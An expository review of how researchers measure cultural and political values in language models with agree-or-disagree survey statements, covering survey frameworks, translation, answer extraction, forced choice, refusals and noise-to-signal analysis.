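# Cultural values in language models' answers to agree-or-disagree questions

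## Cultural values, survey statements and what it would mean for a model to hold a value

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about right and wrong for people all over the world. To find out whether these models lean towards the values of a particular culture, researchers have mostly borrowed a method from social science. They ask a model whether it agrees or disagrees with a value statement, which is a sentence about what is good, right or important, such as "Work is a duty towards society". They then compare its answer with those of people in different countries. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) describe their study, *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, as the first of this kind, and many others have followed.

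A model's answer to a statement can change with the language in which it is asked. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) illustrate this hypothesis with an invented example, in which a model answers "Agree" in English and "Stimme nicht zu" ("disagree") in German to the statement "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time". When they tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on this statement, its most frequent answer was agreement in two of eight European languages, neutrality in three and disagreement in three. Some models are much more consistent across languages than others. On questions from Swiss popular votes, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time and a Mistral model only 50%.

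*What the world thinks about work* (King's College London, 2023) reports that 74% of Germans agree that work is a duty towards society, against 60% of people in the UK. A model that took on the values of each language's speakers should agree more readily in German, but the imagined model does the opposite, so its answers don't support the conclusion that it has British values in English and German values in German. They also don't show that it has one real opinion, which one of the two answers misreports.

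### How a model produces an answer

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). People wrote most of that text, and the model learns their attitudes along with their grammar. Arora and colleagues expected multilingual models to pick up cultural values from the associations between words in each language. Post-training then teaches the model how to respond to a user and what to refuse. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, name its two common forms: instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer.

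The finished model still works by prediction. For a given prompt it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here *T* is the "temperature", a setting that the user or researcher chooses. For example, if "agree" had a probability of 0.45, "neutral" 0.35 and "disagree" 0.20 at a temperature of 1, a hundred independent runs would give about 45 agreements. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would make the most likely answer more probable, giving about 55 agreements. Near zero, the model would agree every time. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore treat each run as a random draw and repeat every question four times.

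If the German version of the question lowers the probability of "agree" to 0.38 and raises that of "neutral" to 0.42, the top answer changes even though the probabilities have barely moved. Anyone who recorded only the top answer would report that the model takes a different position in German.

### What the human surveys measure

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981, in waves several years apart. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and translators produce a version in every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. One WVS item is the statement that work should always come first. The European Values Study is a sister survey with many of the same questions. In its *Master Questionnaire* (2018), respondents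 answer the statement "It is a duty towards society to have children" by choosing one of five options on a Likert scale, an ordered scale that here runs from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They see "I don't know" and "I prefer not to answer" only if they try to skip the question.

Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, and Christian Welzel condensed answers of this kind into a map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuild it from ten items: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two indices, one of post-materialist priorities and one of autonomy. A typical item has people rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. (None of the ten is an agree-or-disagree statement, although studies of models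 often discuss both kinds together.) The procedure starts from each country's mean answer to each item and puts the items on a common scale. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten along which countries differ most, PC1, and the next such sum that is uncorrelated with it, PC2. A last step stretches the two to fit the published chart:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

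The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the vertical one from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) ties the vertical axis to the role of religious doctrine in a society and the horizontal one to people's autonomy from kinship obligations, while the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page also mentions trust and quality of life. To place a model on the map, researchers apply the same weights to its ten answers. The World Values Survey describes countries' movement towards the upper right as "emancipatory moral progression", so it does not regard the map as neutral.

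Geert Hofstede's dimensions come from management research. His first survey, as Arora and colleagues recount, took in 116,000 people at IBM in 40 countries and yielded four dimensions, which later became six. The ends of each scale, in the glosses of Negru and colleagues, are roughly these:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Acceptance of unequal power | Egalitarian values |
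| Individualism | Individual pursuits | The good of the group |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Strong aversion to risk | Acceptance of risk |
| Masculinity (now "motivation towards achievement and success") | Goals, wealth, clearly defined gender roles | Shared quality of life, flexible gender roles |
| Long-term orientation | Giving up quick results for a later good | Immediate gratification |
| Indulgence | Enjoyment, luxury, display | Modesty and self-control |

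The questionnaire has 24 questions, four to a dimension. In one, respondents rate how important it is to have enough time for their personal or home life. In the 2013 version, a country's individualism score is 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work), plus a constant. Each item is the country's mean rating, from 1 for utmost importance to 5 for very little or none, so a country that prizes personal time scores higher. Because the formula uses population averages, researchers who apply it to a model are treating that model as if it were a country. Critics of Hofstede object to equating cultures with countries and doubt that the scores are still up to date.

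Shalom Schwartz's theory starts with individuals instead. It names ten basic values, among them tradition, security, achievement and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The European Social Survey (2023) includes his 21-item scale in every round. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to think up new ideas and be creative, and respondents judge how much that person is like them.

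A country's score on any survey is an average over people who disagree with one another. On the King's College London figures, if one Briton and one German were chosen at random, there would be about a one in six chance that the Briton agrees that work is a duty and the German does not. In the UK, 28% of men think work should always come first, compared with 16% of women. The European Values Study reports a gap between believers and non-believers over whether work is a duty. Scores also change over time. In Britain, agreement that work is a duty was 49% in 1999, 67% in 2018 and 59% in 2022.

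Country means leave out still more information. The Quality of Government Institute's *Work is a duty towards society*, an entry in its database of country statistics, codes the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". A country where everyone answers 3 gets the same mean as one that splits evenly between 1 and 5. The European Values Study numbers its answers in the opposite direction, so merging the two datasets without recoding one would confuse agreement with disagreement. A single "agree" from a model matches the views of most Germans and most Britons, so it doesn't show which country the model is closer to.

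### Positions, advice and choices

An answer to a value statement is a stated position. Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what they choose, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to models. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions about concrete cases. Much of what models do is give advice and converse, which falls between the two. An expressed value is one that shows in those exchanges without anyone having asked for an opinion.

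A model's stated position, expressed values and revealed preferences can differ. For example, its stated position might be to disagree that work should always come first. When a tired employee asks for help planning the week, the model might still fill both weekend days with tasks, and that advice expresses a value. If it manages a calendar, it might move the family dinner each time a client wants the slot, and that pattern reveals a preference.

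### Three readings of "I agree"

When a model answers "I agree" to the statement that work is a duty, the answer may reflect a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to treat work as something people owe one another. This tendency need not involve consciousness or conviction. If this reading is right, the survey measures dispositions in models as it does in people, and the model should show the same tendency in its answers to paraphrases of the statement, in its advice and in its choices.

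The answer may also imitate the writers of the model's training text. A model learns to continue text as its writers would have, so when asked a question in German, it may give the answer that people who write in German tend to give. Labat and colleagues call the extreme version the multitude hypothesis, in which one model effectively contains many monolingual models with different values. They call the opposite case the polyglot, a model that gives the same answer in every language. Imitation would not necessarily reproduce a country's values, because people who publish online are not a random sample of its population and many languages are spoken in several countries. Arora and colleagues kept to 13 languages whose speakers live mainly in one country or a fairly narrow region, which ruled out English and Spanish. In moral judgments, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only a sparse match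 between models' answers and the values of native speakers.

The answer may instead be a trained way of responding. Labat and colleagues found that answers were nearly unanimous across models and languages on statements about sex discrimination in hiring, same-sex parents and the environment. They connect this with post-training for "harmlessness", though they leave the cause open. A trained response can also be acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) lists among the known biases in models' survey answers. If a model acquiesces more in one language than in another, its answers will differ between the two on all sorts of subjects, for reasons unrelated to work or family.

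These readings overlap. People also get their values from their upbringing, so an answer is not shallow just because training produced it. Whether it is shallow depends on how far the model shows the same tendency outside the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who work with political statements, do not attribute stable preferences to models at all. They treat a score as the joint product of the language used and the particular questionnaire.

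### Four conditions for holding a value

A model has a culture-specific value orientation if it shows a stable pattern across many answers that resembles one human population more than others. Four conditions make that claim testable:

1. The answers survive rewording.
2. They hang together as a human population's answers do.
3. They differ by prompt language (the language of the question) or by developer, in the direction of a human culture.
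4. They show in what the model does.

The first check is whether a model's answers survive rewording, because every other check depends on it. Nguyen and Ahmad separate three influences on an answer: chance in the sampling, the wording of the prompt and any cultural signal the model carries. They object that earlier studies credited the cultural signal without ruling out the other two. In their own tests, changing the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units across the Inglehart–Welzel map, about the distance between actual countries. A fair test also includes reversed statements. For example, a model that agrees that work is a duty should disagree that nobody owes society any work. People's answers vary with wording too, so a model's answers need not be perfectly stable, but they must vary less than the difference one wants to interpret. Even then, stability does not establish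 what the answers measure, because a measure can be consistent and still inaccurate.

Coherence matters because people's answers to different questions are correlated. People who care a lot about tradition tend to care less about novelty, for example. A model could match Germany's average on every question while giving a combination of answers that hardly any German gives. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) uses the "self-correlation distance" to compare the correlations among a model's answers with those among people's. Calculating these correlations requires many respondents, and a model is only one, so researchers have to create variation by sampling repeatedly, rewording prompts or assigning characters. None of these methods is guaranteed to produce answers that vary as people's do.

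The difference between the imagined English and German answers is in the wrong direction, since Germans agree more than Britons do. Even a difference in the right direction would be weak evidence if it came from a single statement, because that would happen by chance half the time. Ten unrelated statements would all match by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but value statements are usually related, so ten matches are weaker evidence than those odds imply. Translation also makes the comparison less reliable, because the German version may be a slightly stronger or weaker claim than the English one.

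A model may give the same answers in every language and still lean towards one culture, such as Sweden's. This is why the condition includes developers. If models from every developer gave the same Swedish-sounding answers, the resemblance would be weak evidence of Swedish influence, because similar post-training could also produce it.

Conduct is the hardest condition to meet. It requires a dependable connection between statements and choices, but not a perfect match, since plenty of people value their health and still skip the gym. Suppose a developer trained a model to answer questionnaires exactly as Norwegians do, including the correlations between answers, but left its advice unchanged. It would be odd to say that this model held Norwegian values. An imitation could in principle be so thorough that it carried over into advice and choices and met all four conditions. It would then make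 little difference to someone relying on the model's advice whether the model held the value or only imitated people who do.

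## Writing the statement and reading the model's answer

Researchers have to choose the statements and decide what counts as an answer before they can check whether a model's answers stay the same when the statements are reworded, or whether they resemble those of people in a particular country. Changing either choice can make the same model appear to hold different values.

### Choosing the statements

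Most studies take their statements from an existing survey, because it comes with human answers to compare with the model's. They can rarely use the whole survey. Arora and colleagues built prompts from the World Values Survey but left out two of its 13 categories, economic values and the post-materialist index, because they saw no straightforward way to reword those questions without losing information. Placing a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map requires the post-materialist index, so these prompts can't give it a complete position there.

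Other researchers look for sharper claims than surveys offer. Negru and colleagues took theirs from debates. For *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), team members working in their native languages picked 699 statements from documents published by governments, parties, advocacy groups and news agencies in each country. The statements are in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish and cover immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy.

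This avoids translation, but each language ends up with a different mix of subjects. Immigration accounts for 22 of the 115 Italian statements but only 8 of the 140 English ones. Models without post-training disagreed most in Italian and agreed most in English. The Italian result may be partly due to the choice of statements rather than the language, because immigration drew the most disagreement of any subject in a closer analysis of Llama 3 8B.

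Some of the statements aren't really about values. One is that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth, which is the law in the UK. The team asked models whether each statement was "true". Cohere's model Command-R answered that this one was, while a Mistral model answered that it depended on the jurisdiction. These answers differ in which legal system they assume, and they provide no evidence about attitudes to surrogacy.

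Pistilli and colleagues chose their topics from pressing and divisive public debates. Divisive statements help tell countries or models apart, since a statement that everyone accepts can't separate them, but they are a poor guide to how much the countries or models differ overall. Suppose two models give the same answer to 90 of 100 statements. A researcher who keeps the ten on which they differ and ten on which they agree will find that they disagree half the time, though they disagree on only 10% of the full set.

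A statement can also divide people within countries without distinguishing one country from another. If half of all Germans and half of all Britons accept it, it divides each country as evenly as possible but doesn't help tell the two apart. Issues that divide people may not divide models. *MillStone* (2025) put controversial issues to a range of models, and their answers were nearly identical on 26 of the issues, about a quarter.

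In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) selected in the opposite direction. They asked 205 Sri Lankans about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, such as respect for elders, hospitality and justice. They then built a test of 1,000 questions around these values, and the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the expected answer 95% of the time. But as the researchers acknowledge, people in many other countries hold these values too, so a high score doesn't show a specifically Sri Lankan orientation.

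### When the wording fails with people

Political freedom was one of the eleven values that Muthugala and colleagues dropped. When they asked people directly how important "political freedom" was, many chose answers such as "not very important". People endorsed it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation in which it was at stake. The researchers concluded that people were unfamiliar with the term but did not reject the value, so they relied more on scenarios for abstract values.

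Muthugala and colleagues observed this in a pilot and give no figures for it. People may also have responded to details that the scenarios added. In the full survey, political freedom reached 43%, which was below the cutoff. Peace got 32%, democracy 11% and opposition to corruption 8%. It is hard to believe that 92% of the respondents didn't mind corruption, and the researchers warn against reading the low figures as a measure of how much these values matter in Sri Lanka. If wording can have this effect on how people describe their own values, a model's surprising answer to a bare phrase is weak evidence about the model.

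Scenarios change models' answers as well. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, led eight models through twenty role-played situations and scored their answers on ten value dimensions. At the stages where the effect peaked, the models strongly expressed about 0.75 more dimensions than in reply to direct political questions. The answers also became less robust to paraphrase in the later stages.

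*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared eight more recent leading models with Swiss political parties. It used a voting-advice questionnaire with short policy questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage, and the official summaries of 48 real referendum proposals. On the questionnaire, the models agreed less with parties further to the right (the average rank correlation was −0.77). On the referendums, most of the models agreed most with parties in the centre, and the average correlation was +0.34. The concreteness of the proposals may have changed the models' answers, but the referendums also covered other subjects and allowed only yes or no, while the questionnaire offered four options. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

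### Translating the statement

Researchers need the same statement in each language they compare. Machine translation is cheap, and Arora and colleagues used it for all 13 of their languages. They first translated each sentence with its answer word in place, so that the grammar would be correct. They then translated the answer word separately ("important" becomes "wichtig" in German) and replaced it with a blank in the translated sentence. If the translated sentence used a different word, they found that word with word-alignment software or by hand.

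Muthugala and colleagues translated their training data with Google Translate, using a fixed glossary so that each value always had the same name in Sinhala. They translated 500 examples back into English and compared them with the originals. The average similarity was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical meaning. Human translations are safer where they exist. Labat and colleagues had the European Values Study's own versions in eight languages, and the Swiss study had the government's official texts in four.

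Even a correct translation may change the meaning of a statement. In the European Values Study, the German for "work is a duty" uses "Pflicht", which also appears in the ordinary words for compulsory schooling and conscription. If "Pflicht" sounds more like a legal requirement than "duty" does, a German and a Briton with the same attitude to work could give different answers.

Survey researchers call the property that is missing here measurement equivalence. In a simple model, a person's expected answer is

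expected answer = τ + λ · attitude

where τ is how readily the wording attracts agreement from anyone, and λ is how closely answers follow the attitude. Comparing two countries' averages requires both numbers to be the same in both languages. If τ is 0.3 higher in German, the German average will be 0.3 higher even when attitudes are identical. Translating back won't reveal this, because "Pflicht" comes back as "duty". Researchers can detect it by asking many people several questions on the same subject and checking whether one question attracts more agreement in one language than the others would predict. With a single statement there is nothing to check against.

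Equivalence among people doesn't carry over to models, either. Two versions of a statement may work alike for Germans and Britons, while a model agrees more readily with one of them because its phrasing, or the phrasing of the answer options, is more common in the training text. In CIVICS, English translations of the German statements led to 77 refusals across five models, and the German originals to only 29, although the claims were the same. (One Qwen model produced 257 of the study's 351 refusals, so this is mostly a finding about that model.)

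### Filling a blank

There are several ways to turn a model's output into an answer. The models that Arora and colleagues tested were mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which date from before chatbots and whose main training task was to fill in missing words. The researchers therefore turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and compared two ways of filling it:

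score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

A positive score means that "important" is more probable than "unimportant". No other word affects the score. If "important" had a probability of 0.02 and "unimportant" 0.001, the score would be clearly positive, at 3.0, even though 97.9% of the probability had gone to other words, such as "difficult" or "limited". The score also depends on how common the two words are. "Important" is much more common in English, and the imbalance may be larger or smaller in another language, which would shift that language's scores for reasons unrelated to values.

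None of the correlations between these scores and the human surveys was statistically significant. The highest was 0.50, and with only 13 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate match. The models' scores often didn't match each other either. On individualism, for example, the correlations between pairs of models ran from −0.22 to 0.55, which makes it harder to argue that the models had all learned the same cultural differences from the languages they were trained on.

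### Reading the option letters

A researcher can give a chat model the survey's own answer options, labeled A to E, ask for a letter, and read off the probability that the model gives to each letter as the first token of its reply. This method, which Labat and colleagues used, yields the whole distribution without sampling. It assumes that the reply would begin with the letter and that the letter would match the answer the model goes on to give.

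Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested that assumption on 414 American opinion-poll questions. They compared the most probable letter with the answer each of six models wrote. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused part of the mismatch. The smallest model refused about half the questions in writing, but its letter probabilities could still supply an answer. A considerable mismatch remained even when the model did not refuse.

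The instructions could also distort which letter was most probable. When the prompt included a sample question with "C" as its answer, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than the most probable letters, except in a Mistral model where the two already matched.

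These models are long out of date, but the weakness hasn't gone away with them. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from ten later open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They relabelled the answer options and reversed their order, then measured how often a model gave the same answer, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The results for the larger models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, were:

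| How the answer was obtained | Agreement across versions |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| Model writes one answer, and software blocks anything but a valid option | 0.74 |
| Model reasons first, then writes one valid option | 0.69 |
| Model writes freely, then classifies its own text | 0.76 |

The models had to predict how a particular American or German would answer, so the study doesn't measure the models' own stated positions. But a method whose answers change with the order of the options is no more trustworthy when the question is about the model itself.

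### Written answers and reasoning

The alternative is to let the model write its answer, often many times, and count the results. This also works for commercial models whose developers release few or no probabilities. Researchers then have to determine which option each reply chose. Wang and colleagues found that simple word matching identified the option correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier they trained on about a thousand hand-labelled replies.

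Many current models reason at length before they answer, and researchers can switch this on or off. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives models the same pair of options with two different prompt endings, one asking for only "A" or "B" and the other inviting the model to reason first. Once a model has written three paragraphs in favour of agreeing, the letter for "agree" will have a probability close to 1. That probability doesn't show how uncertain the model is, because another run might have argued for disagreeing. Researchers can measure this uncertainty only by repeating the question and letting the model reason afresh each time.

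Reasoning doesn't clearly give a better answer. Ahnert and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve how well models predicted people's responses. A model's own stated position can't be checked against correct responses, so if reasoning changes the answer, a researcher has no independent way to choose between the two positions.

A model can also state its own distribution of answers, for instance by writing that it gives "agree" 40% and "disagree" 30%. In the same study, this method came closest to matching the spread of opinion in groups of people. But the model generates these figures as text, so a model that writes "40%" for "agree" won't necessarily agree in 40 of 100 runs.

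### Free text and a judge

People rarely ask chatbots to pick from a list of options, so *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared multiple choice with free writing. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the free version, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model had to take a clear stance on each proposition in a blog post, a podcast or a similar format. GPT-4 then judged whether each text expressed agreement, disagreement or neither. Its judgements matched the researchers' own labels at least 99% of the time on a set of 200 texts.

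On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift towards right-wing and libertarian positions. Since no proposition moved from disagreement to agreement, a simpler explanation may be that multiple choice encourages models to agree regardless of content, or that an opinion piece invites objections. The apparent shift in ideology would then depend on which propositions happen to be worded in left-wing or authoritarian terms. Answers also varied within free text, where changing the writing task was enough to turn agreement into disagreement on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

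When a model grades the replies, its grades need checking too. Pistilli and colleagues had Command-R grade each free-text reply from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with a separate category for refusals. Command-R was also one of the five models tested, and by its own grading it had the fewest refusals, 8. A grade of 3 is also hard to interpret, because it could go to a reply that weighs both sides, one that cites a lack of information, or one that makes the answer depend on the country.

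### From probabilities to a position

Even with a reliable distribution in hand, the researcher has to reduce it to a position. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the statement that work should always come first:

| Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The most probable answer is "strongly agree", and a study that sets the temperature to zero will record that every time. Adding up the two sides gives 55% for agreement and 40% for disagreement, a modest majority. Scoring the answers from 5 for "strongly agree" down to 1 gives a mean of

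5(0.30) + 4(0.25) + 3(0.05) + 2(0.20) + 1(0.20) = 3.25

which is close to neutral, although "neither" is the least likely answer of all. So three studies of the same model could report that it strongly agrees, that it leans towards agreement or that it has almost no view.

The summaries can even support opposite conclusions. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.28 and 0.27, the top answer is still "strongly agree", but 55% of the probability is on disagreement. The temperature also affects the mean, which would be 3.52 in the first example at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.

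The right summary of a model's answers depends on the comparison. The model's mean answer is the natural counterpart to a country's average, as long as the distribution is reported too. The most likely answer is closer to what a user sees when a product runs at a low temperature, but it changes too easily to be a good basis for comparing languages.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

All of this assumes that the model will pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues presented the 62 propositions and the four options without telling the models to pick one, four GPT models gave only one valid answer in total. A Mistral model had the highest rate of valid answers, at 76%. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only 6 refused to give any answer.

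Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful prompts, the strongest of which claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. Given those claims, the GPT-3.5 models mostly chose a side and the GPT-4 models mostly didn't. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped answering once the threats were added. The researchers argue that a choice a model makes only under pressure is a poor basis for conclusions about its values.

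In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the post-trained model gave balanced replies to all 84 political prompts. The left-wing lean that other studies report could therefore come from forcing the model to choose, if its default choices happen to be ones that the questionnaire scores as progressive. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice on the grounds that fixed options give a consistent basis for comparing many models. Default choices are also real behaviour, since a user who demands a one-word answer will get one. A forced-choice test can therefore support the claim that one model picks "agree" more often than another when it has to choose, but not the claim that either model would take a side without being forced to.

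A neutral option relieves some of the pressure to take a side. The European Values Study's scale has one, but the Political Compass Test doesn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they preferred, and between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of these into preferences. But *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding an option to skip or decline questions about social groups rarely moved models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

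These results are compatible. Suppose a model answers 100 times and gives 80 neutral answers, 12 agreements and 8 disagreements. Of the answers that take a side, 60% agree, and a forced choice might well give 60% too. The neutral option would then leave the direction of the lean unchanged but show that the model usually takes no side, which matters a great deal if the claim is that the model holds a value.

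### Counting refusals

Some models refuse much more often than others. In *MillStone*, Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a stance, for example in 77% of runs on American socialism and 74% on reparations for slavery. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), four of the five reasoning models failed to give enough answers in at least two of the four survey experiments.

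One response is to leave out models that refuse too often. The Swiss study dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro from its main referendum analysis because it classed 98% of the model's replies in the main condition as refusals. It classed any reply of several paragraphs as a refusal, so a yes vote followed by a long explanation would have counted as one. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which asked models to predict the popularity of American presidential candidates, warns that the models that answer may not be typical of models in general. The missing answers in that study were also not random, since one Claude model gave figures for Donald Trump but refused to give them for Kamala Harris.

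Another option is to assign a value to unreadable answers. On its policy questionnaire, the Swiss study scored each one at the neutral midpoint of the scale, which makes a model that often refuses look more centrist. When the study repeated the analysis with other values, the models still clustered to the left of the average member of parliament.

The effect can be large when refusals are common. If a model agrees with a statement 40 times, disagrees 20 times and refuses 40 times, its agreement rate is 67% when the researcher ignores the refusals and 60% when each refusal counts as half an agreement. The rate would be 80% if the model actually agreed every time it refused, and 40% if it actually disagreed every time. A study that reports the range from 40% to 80% avoids guessing which position the model held when it refused, but still assumes that it held one.

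## Telling a stable position from noise

A model that never refuses may still give different answers to the same value statement, partly by chance. The order of the options, the wording, the tone of the instruction and a tendency to agree with anything can also change the answer. A researcher can measure the variation due to chance by sending exactly the same prompt many times, and can isolate the other influences by setting the temperature to zero and changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

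### Options, labels and wording

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on many versions of each question. Some questions were factual, and others asked about values or opinions, including items from the World Values Survey. The paper's consistency score is the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer, so 1 means that the answer never changed.

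| What changed | Factual questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels (numbers or symbols for A, B, C) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Small spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing the order of the options lowered the score by far the most, to 0.328. That is not far above the 0.25 a model would score by always picking the first of four options, if each option came first equally often. The good score for wording needs careful interpretation because it comes from rewording the instruction, not the value statement. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reworded the survey items themselves, in 6 to 20 ways each, and found that answers sometimes changed with the capitalization of "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

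Researchers usually correct for order effects by showing the options in different orders and averaging the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and so reversed it for half of all samples. Averaging cancels a preference for a position or a letter, but it can't create a view where the model has none. If a model always picks "A", for example, every option gets the same share when the results are averaged over all orders.

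In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. All the models had a substantial bias involving the answer label "A". When the researchers averaged the responses over random orderings of the answer options, models without post-training gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the US population's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

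Many of those questions are about the respondent's own sex, income or health insurance, so a program has no obvious answer. But the study found a related pattern in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, where the models appeared closest to whichever groups were most evenly divided. A model whose answers are spread evenly across the options can therefore seem to match a country simply because people there disagree.

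### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to put a number on how much of an answer is noise. They gave 12 models the ten survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which they rebuilt from the answers of 88 countries. For each model *m* and item *q*, they calculated

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers to one fixed prompt, run with ten different random seeds. σ_prompt comes from 30 instructions: ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", each written in three tones. The neutral instructions only introduced the question, the friendly ones invited the model to share its thoughts, and the "combative" ones told it to be blunt and decisive. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the item. A ratio above 1 means the noise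 in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

Three of the 120 model-item pairs had no ratio because the model refused too often. Among the other 117 pairs, the median ratio was 0.87, and 49 pairs (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. Abortion was the least reliable item, with a median of 1.38, while the autonomy index had a median of 0. Replacing the survey's own phrase with the more convenient "the role of God" made that item less reliable, with a median ratio of 1.45 instead of 0.95.

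The largest shift from tone alone, 2.4 map units, came from Mistral-7B, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, so averaging many friendly prompts would still give a biased position. Under the neutral tone, all ten models that the researchers could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, and this broad result is more trustworthy than any one model's coordinates.

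The 42% itself depends on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Suppose seed noise is 0.4, wording noise is 0.9 and the signal is 1.0:

added: (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3

root sum of squares: √(0.4² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = √0.97 ≈ 0.985

The same item fails the test when the standard deviations are added and passes when they are combined as a root sum of squares. The root sum of squares is the natural choice for independent sources of noise, because their variances add. Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviations as a cautious upper limit on the noise. With the root sum of squares, about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) in their published figures have a ratio above 1. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding also makes the ratios too low by counting some noise twice, because the 30 instructions ran at the default temperature and their spread already includes chance. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are too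 high, because its seed noise was zero by design.

A more serious problem is that the denominator, which the paper calls "cultural signal", measures how far apart the tested models are, not how far apart human cultures are. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be tiny and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the signal and make the other models look more reliable, even though their answers had not changed. So the ratio can show whether one answer is enough to tell a model from the rest of the panel, but not whether it is enough to tell a Swedish pattern of answers from a Nigerian one.

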